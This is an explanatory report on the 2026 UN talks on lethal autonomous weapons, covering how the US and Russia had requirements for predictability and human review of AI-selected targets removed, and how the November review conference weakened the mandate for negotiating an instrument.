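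Switzerland called the draft the minimum basis for going further and warned against more deletions. South Korea, France and Canada could accept it as it stood. By then more than 70 states supported the group's text as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026). But *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that opposition from the two countries put an agreement in doubt on the Friday.

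The US and Russia then pushed through large changes in a closed meeting. 谭's article and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarise the Washington Post's account, which rests on documents and, according to 谭, three people who knew about the talks. The deleted passages included requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that people review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The US and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The Post also found that several of the deleted requirements resembled ones in the Pentagon's directive.

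The words "predictable" and "reliable" do not appear in the December draft, so negotiators must have added them during 2026. Their later removal took away an explicit standard that testers could have applied to the weapon itself. It may make little legal difference, because the final text, according to the chair's summary, still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A commander can hardly anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves inconsistently.

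Nearly 130 countries agreed to the weakened text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Turkey joined on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant human control. It also wanted weapons to remain free to act within mission parameters that a person had already authorised. Austria regretted the late deletions but wanted to begin treaty negotiations on what was left. Human Rights Watch likewise judged the text a sufficient foundation in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). China wanted a next step that everyone could accept, and Russia wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion.

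### The November 2026 review conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the text. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to a count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. To win over Russia and the United States, its supporters first gave up the commitment to a protocol and accepted "an instrument", which might not be binding. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still called for negotiating an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the text no longer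 mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, and the countries had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold supports a treaty, but news reports agree on the result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to US and Russian opposition.

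The new mandate therefore doesn't commit anyone to limits on duration, area or learning, and either country can block them later. Løvold thinks supporters will now have to work outside this convention, as governments did when they negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set stricter limits than a consensus text, but it would probably not bind some of the countries most likely to build weapons that can patrol for a week.
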